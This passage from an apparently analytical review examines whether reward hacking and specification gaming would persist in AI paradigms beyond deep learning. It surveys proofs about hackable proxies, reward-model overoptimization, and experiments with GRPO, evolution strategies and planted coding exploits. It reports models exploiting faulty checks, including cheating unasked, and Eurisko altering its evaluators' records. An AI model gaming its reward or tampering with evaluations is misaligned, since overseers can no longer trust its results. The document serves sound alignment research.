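One objection is that the two explanations are the same. If no finite written objective can cover everything its author cares about, even a perfect designer will leave a loophole, and blaming habits only restates the general explanation. Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues argue in *Inverse Reward Design* (2017) that designers write a reward with particular situations in mind and that new situations inevitably arise. The participants whose rewards worked only when food and water were close together made this kind of mistake.

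A related difficulty is stating everything a system should leave alone, which researchers have called the frame problem since the 1960s. Abrich repaired the two faulty sets of AppWorld checks by adding one count to each, and the new versions rejected all six duplicates. Abrich then applied them to 13 earlier language-model runs that the original checks had passed. In one run, the model had added the right songs to a queue but had also started playing music without being asked, and the repaired check still passed it.

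But some written objectives seem complete for their purpose. The simple reward in Booth and colleagues' grid encoded the task exactly. Nelson and colleagues found that researchers had evolved working robots for each of the field's common tasks, using scores that either counted only success or assumed little about how to achieve it. Those tasks were simple, though, and the more open-ended a task is, the harder it is to list everything that matters. The two explanations may therefore lead to different predictions for narrow tasks but the same predictions for most of what people would want from a transformative AI. That would make the forecast more likely, because better habits in writing objectives would not prevent the gaming.

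### Could better practice make the forecast avoidable?

The opposite objection is that people could learn to write better objectives, so a successor need not game them. There is some evidence that better methods help.

- *Assisted Robust Reward Design* (2021) describes software that searches for situations in which a draft reward leads to bad behaviour. One was a nearly empty road on which a simulated car crashed. The method produced better rewards than the alternatives tested, though the researchers simulated the designers as well.
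- *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025) proposes measuring how closely a reward's ranking of behaviour matches a person's own. The measure can mislead if the stated preferences don't reflect what the person really believes.
- *Audit Where Hacks Pay* (2026) proposes sending some of the answers that pass a weak check to a stronger one during training. A caught cheat then scores worse than an honest failure. This works only as far as the stronger check can be trusted.

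The hacker-fixer loop went further by alternating attacks on a set of checks with repairs to those checks. On KernelBench, it stopped every known attack, as well as new attacks by stronger models. On Terminal Bench, it only reduced the success rate of attacks made without hints from 39% to 17%.

Most of these methods are also specific countermeasures, which the forecast excludes. Hiring attackers to find loopholes, for example, is a precaution against gaming, so its success would show that the forecast's condition matters without disproving the forecast. Ordinary improvements would count against it. If designers routinely rewarded outcomes directly and considered how rewards add up, and gaming became rare as a result, a successor built by such people could behave well without special precautions. Only 30% of Booth and colleagues' participants mentioned how rewards accumulate, so there is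 room for training to help, but the study did not test whether it would.

### Telling the two explanations apart

The most useful evidence would come from running strong optimizers on objectives written without these habits. Such an objective would measure the outcome directly, contain no bonus points, and not result from patching earlier failures. Researchers could apply increasingly strong optimizers to a fixed set of these objectives. Gaming should appear as the search improves if the general explanation is right, but stay rare if the shared-habits explanation is right.

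The hardened benchmarks are the closest existing test, but their results are mixed. They are also a poor match because the loop hardened them by repeated patching and only language models attacked them. A cheaper experiment would repeat Booth and colleagues' study after teaching half the participants to reward only outcomes. If the trained group wrote far fewer faulty rewards, habits would clearly explain many of the flaws, though this would not show whether stronger search could find others.

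Researchers would have to agree beforehand on what counts as a carefully written objective. Otherwise, whenever a system gamed an objective, a defender of the shared-habits explanation could say it had not been written carefully enough, and no result could count against the explanation.

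## Does the choice of optimizer change whether gaming appears?

Mathematical proofs about objectives support the argument from recurrence without relying on any recorded case or on a disputable judgment about whether someone wrote the objective carefully enough. They establish only that a flawed objective can lead an optimizer to the wrong result. Finding out how often this happens requires experiments that keep one objective and change the optimizer.

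### When a proxy reverses the right order

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, judge a proxy by how it ranks policies. A policy is a rule for choosing actions, and its value under a reward function is the total reward it earns on average. Write J₁ for value under the proxy and J₂ for value under the true reward. The pair is hackable if there are two policies, π and π′, such that

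J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′).

An optimizer that moves from π to π′ raises its score and makes the real result worse.

Their small example is a robot that cleans a house with an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. The owner values each clean room equally, so the true reward is [1, 1, 1]. Suppose the owner forgets the kitchen and rewards the robot by [1, 1, 0]. This pair is unhackable, because a plan that scores lower on the proxy never leaves more rooms clean than one that scores higher. The lower-scoring plan cleans at least one fewer of the attic and bedroom, and it can make up for only one room by cleaning the kitchen.

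If the owner forgets the bedroom too, the proxy is [1, 0, 0]. Cleaning only the attic now earns 1 point, while cleaning the bedroom and kitchen earns nothing, although the owner would prefer two clean rooms to one. Ignoring differences in importance can also be harmless or harmful. If the rooms' true values are [1, 1.5, 2], a proxy of [1, 1, 1] is unhackable. If the kitchen is worth 3 instead, cleaning it alone is better than cleaning the attic and bedroom (3 against 2.5), but the proxy gives 1 point for the kitchen and 2 for the other two rooms together.

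The main theorem mostly rules out an imperfect but safe proxy, though these examples suggest a careful designer could settle for one. If the system can choose among all policies, including those that act partly at random, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks every policy exactly as the true reward does, or if one of the two rewards gives every policy the same value and so can't be used to choose between them.

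The forgotten kitchen example shows why randomness matters. A robot that always cleans the attic and nothing else earns a proxy reward of 1 and a true reward of 1. A robot that always cleans the kitchen and cleans the attic 90% of the time earns a proxy reward of 0.9 and a true reward of 1.9, so the worse robot scores higher on the proxy. Total reward is a weighted sum of how often the system takes each action in each situation, so two rewards with different weights value some trade between actions differently. A random policy can make that trade in very small amounts, so the two rewards can rank a pair of policies in opposite orders even if they never do so when each room is either always or never cleaned.

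Skalse and colleagues show that the theorem still applies if we consider only policies that score close to the maximum on the proxy, or only nearly deterministic policies. It does not apply to a finite set of policies. For any true reward over such a set, there is a useful proxy that ranks the policies slightly differently and is still unhackable. A successor to deep learning that searched a finite set of deterministic programs might fall under this exception. Its designers would still have to find one of the unhackable proxies, and the theorem gives no reason to think that the obvious choices are among them.

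Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that their definition is strict. It counts reversals of any size, including ones that no optimizer would ever come across. For example, a dishwashing reward is hackable simply because it would give a low score to a policy that solved climate change but left the plates dirty, even though nobody expects a dishwashing robot to find that policy. The proofs also assume a finite environment and a reward that depends only on the current situation and action.

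### When a proxy leaves something out

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, model a different mistake, which is to omit something people value. In their model, a person cares about several attributes of the world and always prefers more of each, but limited resources force trade-offs. A robot changes the world step by step to raise a proxy that mentions only some of the attributes. They prove that the person ends up worse off than any level one cares to name, given these assumptions:

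- The proxy omits at least one attribute, rises with every attribute it does mention, and never changes.
- The robot eventually raises the proxy as far as it will go.
- Pushing the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or undesirable. Diminishing returns are one common reason for this.
- At least one omitted attribute can fall low enough to do the damage.

Their example is a system that recommends content. The designer values advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being, and total value is the sum of the four. Resources limit the sum of the squares of these four values to 100. The proxy counts only revenue and engagement, because those are easier to measure. The table follows one possible path from a starting point chosen to keep the arithmetic simple.

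| Stage | Revenue | Engagement | Diversity | Well-being | Proxy | True value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 1 | 7 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| Partway | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| Later | 7 | 7 | 1 | 1 | 14 | 16 |
| Proxy at its maximum | 7.07 | 7.07 | 0 | 0 | 14.14 | 14.14 |

Optimizing the proxy helps at first, because the system began with too little revenue and engagement. After the halfway point, every further gain on the proxy does more harm than good. The loss stops at 14.14 here because a negative value uses up as many resources as a positive one of the same size. In the general theorem, omitted attributes can keep falling, which frees up more resources.

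In the model, the person does better if the robot must leave the omitted attributes as it found them. Frequent revisions of the proxy can also help, but Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell guarantee an improvement only if each new proxy covers the attributes that matter most at that moment, and if the robot wastes no resources and changes the world slowly enough for the person to react. Without such limits on its behaviour, the robot might ruin an omitted attribute for a tiny gain on the proxy, and the only safe choice would be to switch it off at once.

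### From a bad optimum to a search that reaches it

Neither proof involves a neural network. Skalse and colleagues make no assumption about the path an optimizer takes through the possible policies, and Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell note that their result holds whatever algorithm the robot uses. The proofs therefore support the general explanation in a way that another anecdote could not. They also weaken the shared-habits explanation, since a proxy that leaves out the kitchen is hackable however carefully the owner specified the other two rooms.

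But a harmful policy can exist without any search finding it. Skalse and colleagues write that "*hackability* is far from a guarantee of hacking". Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell rule out this possibility by assuming that their robot always pushes the proxy to its limit. Real searches stop when the money runs out or progress slows. A recommender that stopped at the halfway stage in the table would have done as well as the resources allow. A weaker optimizer can therefore produce a better result from the same flawed objective.

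Even deliberately flawed objectives do not always lead to gaming. In 2022, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt built faulty proxy rewards for nine reinforcement-learning settings. According to Skalse and colleagues, optimizing the proxy led to gaming in five of the nine.

*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) studies how likely a bad result is when an agent optimizes an objective defined on outcomes. *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) describes that paper as finding that such an agent does catastrophically badly with high probability when the space of outcomes is large. The agent in that model selects directly among outcomes, but a real optimizer has to search for them and may settle on a different one. Experiments are needed to show how often real searches arrive at a harmful optimum.

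### Two optimizers against one learned reward

Developers often train language models against a reward model, a network trained to predict which of two answers a person would prefer. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured the effects of optimizing too strongly against such a model. Collecting enough human ratings would have been too expensive, so a large reward model supplied the ratings instead. The researchers called its scores the gold reward. Smaller reward models, trained on 90,000 of its judgments in the main experiments, served as proxies for it.

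They then applied two optimizers to the same proxies. Best-of-n sampling generates n answers and keeps the one with the highest proxy score, without training anything. Reinforcement learning changes the language model itself so that it produces higher-scoring answers. To measure how far each method had moved from the starting model, they used the KL divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions, and took its square root, d. The gold reward R followed these curves:

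- Best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)
- Reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

In both formulas, α describes how quickly optimization raises the gold reward at first, and β describes how strongly the proxy's flaws reduce it. The researchers fitted both numbers separately for each optimizer. With invented values of α = 1 and β = 0.25, the best-of-n curve peaks at d = 2 with a gold reward of 1 and falls to zero at d = 4. With invented values of α = 1 and β = 0.5, the reinforcement-learning curve peaks at about d = 2.7 with a gold reward of about 1.4 and falls to zero at about d = 7.4. In the experiments, the proxy score kept rising after the gold reward started to fall.

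Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula after seeing results for n up to 1,000. It then correctly predicted results for n up to 60,000, so it does more than describe the data they already had.

Reinforcement learning needed a much larger KL divergence than best-of-n, both to improve the answers and to make them worse. Gao and colleagues concluded that KL divergence is a poor way to compare the amount of optimization done by the two methods. When they compared the methods at equal proxy scores instead, the results were much more similar, although reinforcement learning reached a higher peak gold reward.

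So a procedure that only generates answers and selects among them over-optimized the same proxies as one that trains. This is evidence against blaming reinforcement learning for gaming, but much weaker evidence against blaming neural networks, because in both cases one network wrote the answers and another scored them. Some flaws may be typical of learned scores. For example, if longer answers are usually better in the training data, a reward model may keep rewarding length after it stops helping.

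Gao and colleagues also describe a loss that occurs with any selection procedure. Suppose the proxy equals the true quality plus independent random error, and both are normally distributed with the same spread. An answer that scores 2 points above average is then expected to be only 1 point better than average, because random error accounts for half of its expected advantage. True quality still rises with the score in this model, so random error cannot explain why the gold reward fell. Gao and colleagues attribute most of the fall to answers unlike any that the reward model had seen in training.

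Aouad and colleagues repeated the basic design with newer models and a gold model of 70 billion parameters. They compared best-of-n with exponential tilting, which gives more weight to high-scoring answers from a fixed pool and approximates an ideal form of reinforcement learning. The best achievable gold reward grew roughly as the square root of log M, where M is the number of human-style comparisons. A formula of that kind explained between 95% and 99% of the variation for both methods, and the two never differed by more than about one percentage point. The study did not train a language model on the reward, so it compares two idealised searches rather than two training methods.

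They also proved a limit that applies to every method of selecting answers, at least in a simplified model where true quality is normally distributed. The average gain over the starting model cannot exceed

σ√(2 × min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}),

where σ is the spread of true quality, K is the allowed KL divergence and p is the share of possible answers that suit a given prompt. With σ and p both set to 1 and no limit on K, 600 comparisons allow a gain of at most 3.8, and 300,000 allow at most 5.2. Five hundred times as much information about what people want raises the ceiling by only 37%. Past that ceiling, a better optimizer can still find higher proxy scores but no further real improvement on average.

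A given reward can still suit one optimizer better than another. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) warns that drawing more answers in best-of-n sampling makes it easier to find one that exploits the reward model's errors. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) proves that a reward model that ranks every answer correctly is always the best choice for best-of-n, but in reinforcement learning it can lead to worse results than a less accurate one. In that case the learner does badly without gaming the reward. Booth and colleagues also found that how well a reward function worked depended on the learning algorithm.

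### Evolution strategies and the two-prompt test

*Evolution Strategies at Scale* (Qiu, Gan and colleagues, 2025) makes the most direct claim that the optimizer matters. Its abstract reports "less tendency to reward hacking" in language models tuned with evolution strategies, the method behind the Q\*bert player, than in those tuned with reinforcement learning. In each round, the researchers made 30 copies of a model, added random noise to all the billions of numbers in each copy, scored the copies, and shifted the original towards the changes that had scored well.

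The evidence comes from one task, in which Qiu and colleagues trained the language model Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct to give shorter answers. The reward was the negative of the difference in length between the model's answer and the shortest correct one, so it depended on length alone. If asked for the capital of France, the model would score as well for "Milan" as for "Paris". They trained the model on two prompts, an addition sum and a riddle about penguins, and tested it on eight more. They compared evolution strategies with GRPO, a widely used form of reinforcement learning, and ran each setting four times. They describe the hacking as short answers made of nonsensical symbols.

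| Method | Penalty for drifting from the original model | Gaming | Conciseness score | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 0 | In some runs | 0.867 ± 0.054 | 0.861 |
| GRPO | 0.01 | In some runs | 0.871 ± 0.060 | 1.354 |
| GRPO | 0.0167 | None | 0.911 ± 0.038 | 1.591 |
| GRPO | 0.0464 | None | 0.881 ± 0.062 | 1.384 |
| Evolution strategies, less noise | Not used | None | 0.889 ± 0.004 | 0.274 |
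| Evolution strategies, more noise | Not used | None | 0.919 ± 0.008 | 0.813 |

The lack of gaming with evolution strategies doesn't seem to come from weak optimization. They scored about as well as GRPO on average, excluding the runs that gamed the reward. On a separate arithmetic puzzle, they beat reinforcement learning with all seven models tested.

However, Qiu and colleagues give no rate of gaming, and the samples are small, with only eight runs of evolution strategies in the table. Even if the method gamed the reward in 31% of runs, eight runs would all be clean 5% of the time. A modest increase in the penalty also stopped GRPO from gaming, so on this task changing the penalty made as much difference as changing the optimizer. Evolution strategies are also not immune to gaming in general, since the Q\*bert player trained with them found and exploited a bug that nobody knew about.

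Qiu and colleagues offer a plausible explanation for the difference between the two methods, but they say direct evidence for it is still to come. Reinforcement learning makes a random choice at every word fragment, which gives it many chances to find a trick. Evolution strategies make random changes to the model once and then score whole answers. They also favour a model whose slightly altered copies score well too, and Qiu and colleagues argue that this is rarely true of a model that games the task.

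This may not hold elsewhere, because in program repair, wrong patches that passed every test far outnumbered correct ones. If most high-scoring solutions in an area are bad, a method that favours solutions with high-scoring neighbours could favour the bad ones.

A later paper, *Beyond the Best Guess* (2026), builds on the tuning method. It compares models tuned by evolution strategies with models tuned by reinforcement learning, based on how many mathematical problems each can solve when allowed several attempts. This measures ability, so it isn't evidence for or against the claim about gaming.

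### Does the path of training matter?

Researchers have also kept reinforcement learning and changed only how it updates the model. In *Directional Alignment Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, Deng, Huang and colleagues (2026) argue that gaming begins when training drifts away from a steady direction. They call the study preliminary. It used one small model, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, trained on math problems with a loophole they had planted in the prompts.

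The change that training makes to a network's weights has a dominant direction, which accounts for much of the improvement. Deng and colleagues compared this direction after 20 and 80 training steps, on a scale where 1 means identical. The similarity averaged about 0.8 in a run without gaming and was about 0.2 lower in a run with gaming, where it fell below 0.1 in some layers.

To try to prevent the drift, they trained the model briefly on clean examples, recorded the main directions of change, and allowed reinforcement learning to move the model only along those directions. The rank in the table below is the number of permitted directions. For comparison, they tested gradient regularization and sharpness-aware minimization, two existing methods that smooth the training process. The table gives the true reward, measured without the loophole.

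| Method | Peak | After one pass through the data | After two passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 0.505 | 0.190 | 0.00 |
| Gradient regularization | 0.509 | 0.39 | 0.00 |
| Sharpness-aware minimization | 0.525 | 0.44 | 0.00 |
| Permitted directions, rank 1 | 0.522 | 0.516 | 0.514 |
| Permitted directions, rank 5 | 0.530 | 0.518 | 0.529 |
| Permitted directions, rank 10 | 0.541 | 0.532 | 0.510 |

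Ordinary reinforcement learning was exploiting the loophole heavily within about 50 steps. The smoothing methods delayed the collapse but did not prevent it, so stopping after one pass would have led to an overestimate of how much they helped. Smoothing had looked more promising in earlier work by Ackermann and colleagues, also from 2026. Deng and colleagues report that this work linked gaming to sharp minima, which are solutions that stop working well after a small change to the weights. This resembles Qiu and colleagues' suggestion that gaming solutions have few good solutions near them.

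Deng and colleagues' experiment cannot establish their claim that drift is a more fundamental cause of gaming than a badly designed reward, because the reward contained a planted loophole in every run, and without it there would have been nothing to exploit. The drift may also be a result of gaming, since a model that switches from solving problems to using a shortcut has to change in a new direction. Restricting the direction did prevent the collapse, which is better evidence that drift is a cause. But the permitted directions came from clean examples of the intended task, so the restricted optimizer used information about the designers' intent that the ordinary one lacked.

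The method was also designed to stop gaming, which makes it a specific countermeasure in the forecast's sense, so its success does not count against the forecast. But if a successor used evolution strategies for ordinary reasons, such as speed or stability, and gaming turned out to be rare, that would count against the strong form.

### When gaming is hard to produce

*Investigating reward hacking*, by the research group EleutherAI, describes an experiment in which gaming mostly failed to appear. The group wanted to watch gaming emerge during reinforcement learning so that it could test ways of detecting it. Its researchers built about 750 coding problems with 26 kinds of exploitable check. The problem descriptions even contained hints from which a model could, in principle, work out the exploit.

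The researchers trained Qwen 3 models with 8 and 14 billion parameters on these problems and varied the exploits, the settings and the number of attempts. The models learned to game very slowly, if at all, unless the prompt told them to look for exploits. In one run, measured gaming grew about five times more slowly than the reward. Even this measure overstated the gaming, since many of the apparent exploits were genuine but faulty attempts that passed a weak test.

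They then trained models directly on examples of 13 kinds of exploit and tested them on the other 13. When the prompt asked for exploits, Qwen 3 32B and OpenAI's GPT-OSS 20B each found about 35% of them. When it did not, GPT-OSS 20B still used an exploit in about 25% of cases and Qwen 3 32B in under 5%. Both are large neural networks that had received the same extra training, so the difference in how often they cheated unasked must come from the original models.

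Gao and colleagues had found that the starting model made little difference, since language models with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters overshot the proxy by similar amounts. But they compared only two sizes and varied nothing else about the model. EleutherAI compared models from different developers, and the models' earlier training differed in many ways that outsiders cannot see.

Deng and colleagues' model learned its loophole in about 50 steps, while the larger, newer models that EleutherAI used, from the same developer, barely learned theirs. The tasks and exploits also differed, so we can't tell from this comparison which difference mattered. One likely reason is that some loopholes are much easier to find than others. EleutherAI's researchers also had the resources only for runs of a certain length, and Deng and colleagues' results show how much a longer run can change the result.

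### What carries over to a new optimizer

All these experiments used a neural network with both optimizers, even where the second optimizer looks quite different. *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society* (2026) replaces reinforcement learning with an evolutionary search that uses the same reward function, but a language model writes and combines the strategies that the search selects. Experiments of this kind can show whether the training method matters, but not whether a system with no network would game its objective more or less often. The modest version of the network-specific explanation, that other systems also game their objectives but networks do so more, is therefore still open.

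The proofs also apply to AI built without deep learning. Any optimizer that searches a broad range of behaviour against an imperfect score could, in principle, raise the score while making the result worse. Older programs without neural networks did exactly this. Together, the proofs and these cases suggest that gaming is possible for optimizers in general.

The rate of gaming seems to depend heavily on the training setup. It changed with the size of a penalty in Qiu and colleagues' runs, with the restrictions on training in Deng and colleagues', and with the starting model in EleutherAI's. The strong form of the forecast needs an estimate of the rate for an optimizer that nobody has built, and a rate measured on today's language models is therefore a poor estimate of it.

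The weak form is less sensitive, but it could still be wrong. The earlier invented example assumed a 1% rate of gaming, which gives a 99% chance of at least one case among 500 objectives. If a successor gamed five times less often, which is about the gap between EleutherAI's two models, that chance would fall to 63%.

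## Which successors to deep learning would the evidence reach?

Every clear case of gaming, from Lenat's credit-stealing rule to today's chatbots, had three features. A process favoured whatever scored highest, the score missed part of what its designers wanted, and the search was strong enough, or the loophole easy enough, for the system to find high-scoring behaviour that nobody had intended.

The recorded cases give no reason to expect gaming when the objective has no gap, when the system rarely finds the gaps, or when there is no test to get around. The simple reward in Booth and colleagues' grid had no gap, so a stronger learner would only have become better at eating. EleutherAI's coding problems had many gaps, but the models barely found them. Ofria's digital organisms had no test to get around until Ofria started testing them.

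The evidence therefore applies only to successors that share all three, which is hard to check for a system nobody has built.

### Carrying a finding over to something nobody can test

The philosopher Daniel Steel wrote about this kind of problem in *Across the Boundaries* (2008). He uses "extrapolation" to mean applying a causal finding from a case that researchers can study to a different case that they can't study fully. The simplest policy is to assume that a finding carries over unless there is a reason to think otherwise. In *Escaping the extrapolator's circle*, a review of the book, Trott points out that this policy makes extrapolation easier to justify the less we know about the two cases, because we can name fewer differences between them. The argument from recurrence has this fault if it rests only on gaming having appeared in several kinds of optimizer and on our knowing no reason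 why it wouldn't appear in the next one.

Steel proposes comparing mechanisms instead. His main example is aflatoxins, poisons made by moulds that grow on spoiled food. They cause liver cancer in rats, but researchers did not find this effect in mice. People who had eaten them had more liver cancer than others, but many of them also had hepatitis B, a leading cause of the disease, and a controlled trial would have been unethical. Researchers therefore compared how the three species process the poison. The early chemistry was similar in all three, but mice then made the poison harmless much more efficiently than rats or humans did, so rats were the better guide to humans.

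The difficulty with this method is called the extrapolator's circle. To know that two cases share a mechanism, we seem to need to know how the second one works, and if we knew that, we wouldn't need the first. *Extrapolation of causal effects* (Khosrowi, 2019) explains Steel's answer, which is that we only need to compare the cases at a late stage that the whole effect must pass through. If the cause still makes a difference at that stage, earlier differences between the cases can't have blocked it.

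We can break gaming into stages in the same way.

1. The score leaves something out.
2. Some unintended behaviour therefore scores highly.
3. The search produces that behaviour.
4. The scoring process keeps it.

The last stage holds for anything that maximizes a score. People can check the first two by studying the objective alone, as Knox and colleagues did with reward formulas for self-driving cars. Optimizers are most likely to differ at stage 3, which every case of gaming requires. Testing a small prototype on objectives with known loopholes would give some evidence about that stage without requiring the full system.

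Khosrowi doubts that Steel's method works well for predictions. The aflatoxin researchers wanted to explain cancers that had already occurred. A charity might instead want to know whether free bed nets would reduce malaria in a region where nobody has handed any out. People there might use the nets for fishing, and no existing data from the region could show this. Handing out nets would settle the question but leave nothing to extrapolate. The forecast about a successor to deep learning is also this harder kind of prediction.

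Khosrowi suggests testing parts of the mechanism separately, for example by trying the insecticide on local mosquitoes and asking people what they would do with a net. Their answers may be unreliable, but asking is better than just hoping the nets will work. The equivalents for AI are testing prototypes, auditing objectives, and reading what the builders say they plan to do.

Even where the method works, it doesn't establish the strong form of the forecast. *Comparative process tracing* (Russo 2009) sets out the theorem behind it. If a factor promotes some outcome in rats, and its mechanisms never pull in opposite directions, then it also promotes the outcome in humans as long as the mechanism is intact in at least some of them. This is enough for the weak form, in which gaming happens at least once, but it doesn't show how often gaming happens.

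Gaming may not satisfy the theorem's other condition either. Stronger search can find the intended solution as well as the loophole, and in a study by Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues, more reasoning sometimes reduced gaming by language models.

*Extrapolation, Analogy, and Comparative Process Tracing* suggests that some extrapolation may not require comparing mechanisms. The theorems about flawed proxies are perhaps an example, since they apply to any optimizer that meets their assumptions.

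A new paradigm could also change the conditions that produced the earlier cases. Steel describes an irrigation project that let Malaysian villagers grow two rice crops a year instead of one. At first almost everyone gained. But landowners now had to harvest quickly, so they rented machines instead of hiring poorer neighbours, and they no longer needed the feasts and bonuses that had secured those neighbours' labour. Similarly, a successor that learned well without bonus points might remove some of today's faulty objectives.

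### Program search and hybrids

The table applies the three conditions to five candidates. The judgments are provisional, since most of these systems don't exist.

| Candidate | Does it maximize a score? | Would the score miss something? | Could the search find the gap? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Program search | Yes | Yes, when a few examples stand in for a rule | Probably, since even weak searches did so in program repair |
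| Large-scale evolutionary search | Yes, if it has a fitness function | Yes, for most open-ended tasks | Yes |
| Brain-like reinforcement learning | Yes | Probably, if people write the reward as code | Yes, if it plans as well as people do |
| Whole brain emulation | Not one that its builders wrote | Only while they are tuning the emulation | Unclear |
| Systems with no single objective | No | No clear meaning | No clear meaning |

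Program search looks for a short program that explains a set of examples. Case and Danger (2026), in *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, describe AlexNot, which does this by evolutionary search with no neural network. They tested it on ARC-AGI-2, a set of puzzles in which a few pairs of coloured grids illustrate a hidden rule and the solver must apply it to a new grid. AlexNot scored 13.33% on the public puzzles, using about 30 seconds of processor time on each.

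AlexNot scores candidate programs explicitly, and a program can score highest without following the rule the puzzle's author intended. Suppose that in every example the shape that survives is both the largest and the only red one. "Keep the red shape" and "keep the largest shape" fit the examples equally well. If the first makes a shorter program, it scores higher, even if the author meant the second. The top-scoring program then gives the wrong answer, like a GenProg patch that passes every test but is still wrong. This fits the definition of gaming, though many people would call it an honest mistake. AlexNot reduces the risk by keeping a range of candidate programs instead of only the highest-scoring one.

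Case and Danger do not want the field to return to purely symbolic AI. Their combination of AlexNot and a neural system scored 31.53% on the leaderboard of a competition that uses the same kind of puzzle. If hybrids continue to do better, the successor that emerges from program search may still depend on deep learning, in which case the forecast would not cover it.

The start-up Ndea, founded by the AI researchers François Chollet and Mike Knoop, is trying to build general AI on program search. *Ndea*, a page in the directory of the start-up investor Y Combinator, lists the company as active, with a team of 15, and gives its first goal as merging deep learning with program synthesis, the automatic construction of programs. Dissatisfaction with deep learning is behind this approach. Chollet's textbook *Deep Learning with Python* describes a deep learning model as a curve fitted to data and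 then frozen, which limits how well it can adapt to anything new.

Whether Ndea's system would count as "without deep learning" depends on which description one uses. In a design reported by the news site The Decoder, a neural component suggests promising candidates and a symbolic search assembles them into a program. Without the suggestions, the search would have far too many combinations to try, so removing the network would probably remove most of the system's ability. Summify's *François Chollet*, an automatically generated summary of a 2026 interview with Chollet, describes a more radical plan. According to the summary, Ndea wants to replace gradient descent, the standard way of training neural networks, with "symbolic descent", a method that finds the shortest symbolic model of the data. The summary gives the perceived chance of success as around 10–15%.

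The forecast would cover a system of that kind if it became transformative. The system's score would be hard to game as long as it only predicted data it could not influence, because correcting each wrong prediction makes the total description longer. A gap between the score and what people want would open once they used the model to choose actions, since somebody would then have to score those actions. The summary also mentions a wish to remove people from the continuous improvement loop. Eurisko is a warning here, because its H59 rule could earn undeserved credit only by altering the records that Lenat used to judge it.

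### Evolution and brain-like learning

The evidence applies most directly to large-scale evolutionary search, since most of the cases without a neural network involved evolutionary algorithms. More computing power would strengthen the search but would not fix flaws in the fitness function.

It is less clear that anyone will reach transformative AI through evolutionary search. Chollet thinks one form of it, genetic algorithms, could produce breakthroughs if it received as much investment as language models, according to Summify. But the large evolutionary systems in the news, such as AlphaEvolve, rely on language models.

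Such work can easily return to neural networks, as happened recently at the technology company Cognizant. Cognizant's *Small AI Model Reaches 76% on ARC-AGI 1* (2026) reports that its researchers set out to train a fitness function that would guide evolution to the right answers on an earlier set of ARC puzzles. The fitness function worked less well than they had hoped, but a small neural network they had built to propose answers for testing it solved about 76% of the public puzzles by itself. If the original plan had succeeded, evolution would have been maximizing a learned score, much as the optimizers in Gao and colleagues' experiments did when they over-optimized their reward models.

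Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, expects the successor to deep learning to be brain-like reinforcement learning. In *Foom & Doom 2*, Byrnes (2025) uses "brain-like AGI" (artificial general intelligence) to mean a system that can do what people do, such as inventing a new technology, by the same algorithmic tricks as the human brain. He classes it as a kind of reinforcement learning that nobody has invented yet. It would build a model of the world, use the model to plan, and judge its plans with a learned estimate of future reward. Byrnes expects it to be more like MuZero, a DeepMind program that mastered board games and Atari games, than like a language model.

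The comparison with MuZero matters because MuZero uses deep neural networks. Byrnes also counts brain-like AGI as machine learning, which for him includes algorithms that nobody has thought of yet. His prediction is therefore only partly about leaving deep learning. It bears on the forecast if someone finds an algorithm that learns as the brain does without deep networks, but otherwise it describes a different kind of deep learning system.

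Such a system would probably meet all three conditions. Byrnes expects people to write its reward as code, and he thinks nobody yet knows what that code should be. The search would be strong almost by definition, since he has in mind systems that could carry out something like a moon landing on the first attempt.

### Emulated brains and systems with no objective

Whole brain emulation means copying a particular brain's structure in enough detail that software behaves as the brain would. Nobody has yet done this with a human brain. An emulated person would have the original's motives and might cheat on an exam if the original would have. But the builders would not have written a score for that mind to maximize, so the person's past would be better evidence than GenProg of whether the emulation would cheat.

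Building a brain emulation could still involve optimizing a score. If the builders couldn't measure every connection in the brain, they might use a program to adjust the unknown ones until the simulated activity matched recordings from the real brain. The program could find settings that match the recordings but simulate the person inaccurately. In that case the program would be gaming its objective, and the finished mind might be faulty but wouldn't be gaming anything itself.

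Some researchers would prefer a system with no fixed objective. *Evolution and the Knightian Blind Spot of Machine Learning* contrasts reinforcement learning with biological evolution, which produces creatures that cope with situations unlike anything their ancestors met. Evolution does this without following an explicit theory or a mathematical gradient. The paper suggests looking for ways to give algorithms the same robustness, including through artificial life and open-ended search, which keeps producing new things without a set target.

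"Gaming its objectives" has no clear meaning for a system that nobody has given a task. A parasite that lives off its host isn't cheating, for example. But the phrase can regain its meaning as soon as a researcher imposes a goal, as Ofria did when he tried to limit how fast his organisms replicated.

Anyone who wants useful work from an open-ended system would also have to reward or select useful behaviour at some later stage, and the forecast would apply to that stage.

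### How far have earlier findings travelled?

Findings about one kind of system sometimes hold for very different ones. In 2013, researchers discovered adversarial examples, inputs with small changes that cause a neural network to make a mistake. Since then, developers have started training networks on vast amounts of general data before giving them a task, and networks have learned to pick up new tasks from a few examples. Even after both changes, networks still have this weakness, and training them on such inputs is still the main partial remedy.

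Some research in biology has applied more widely. Some of the founders of molecular biology studied viruses that infect bacteria, although other biologists doubted that anything so simple could teach them much. This work led to the discovery of restriction enzymes, the basis of genetic engineering. Jacques Monod's research on how a gut bacterium switches its genes on and off also helped explain gene regulation in far more complex organisms.

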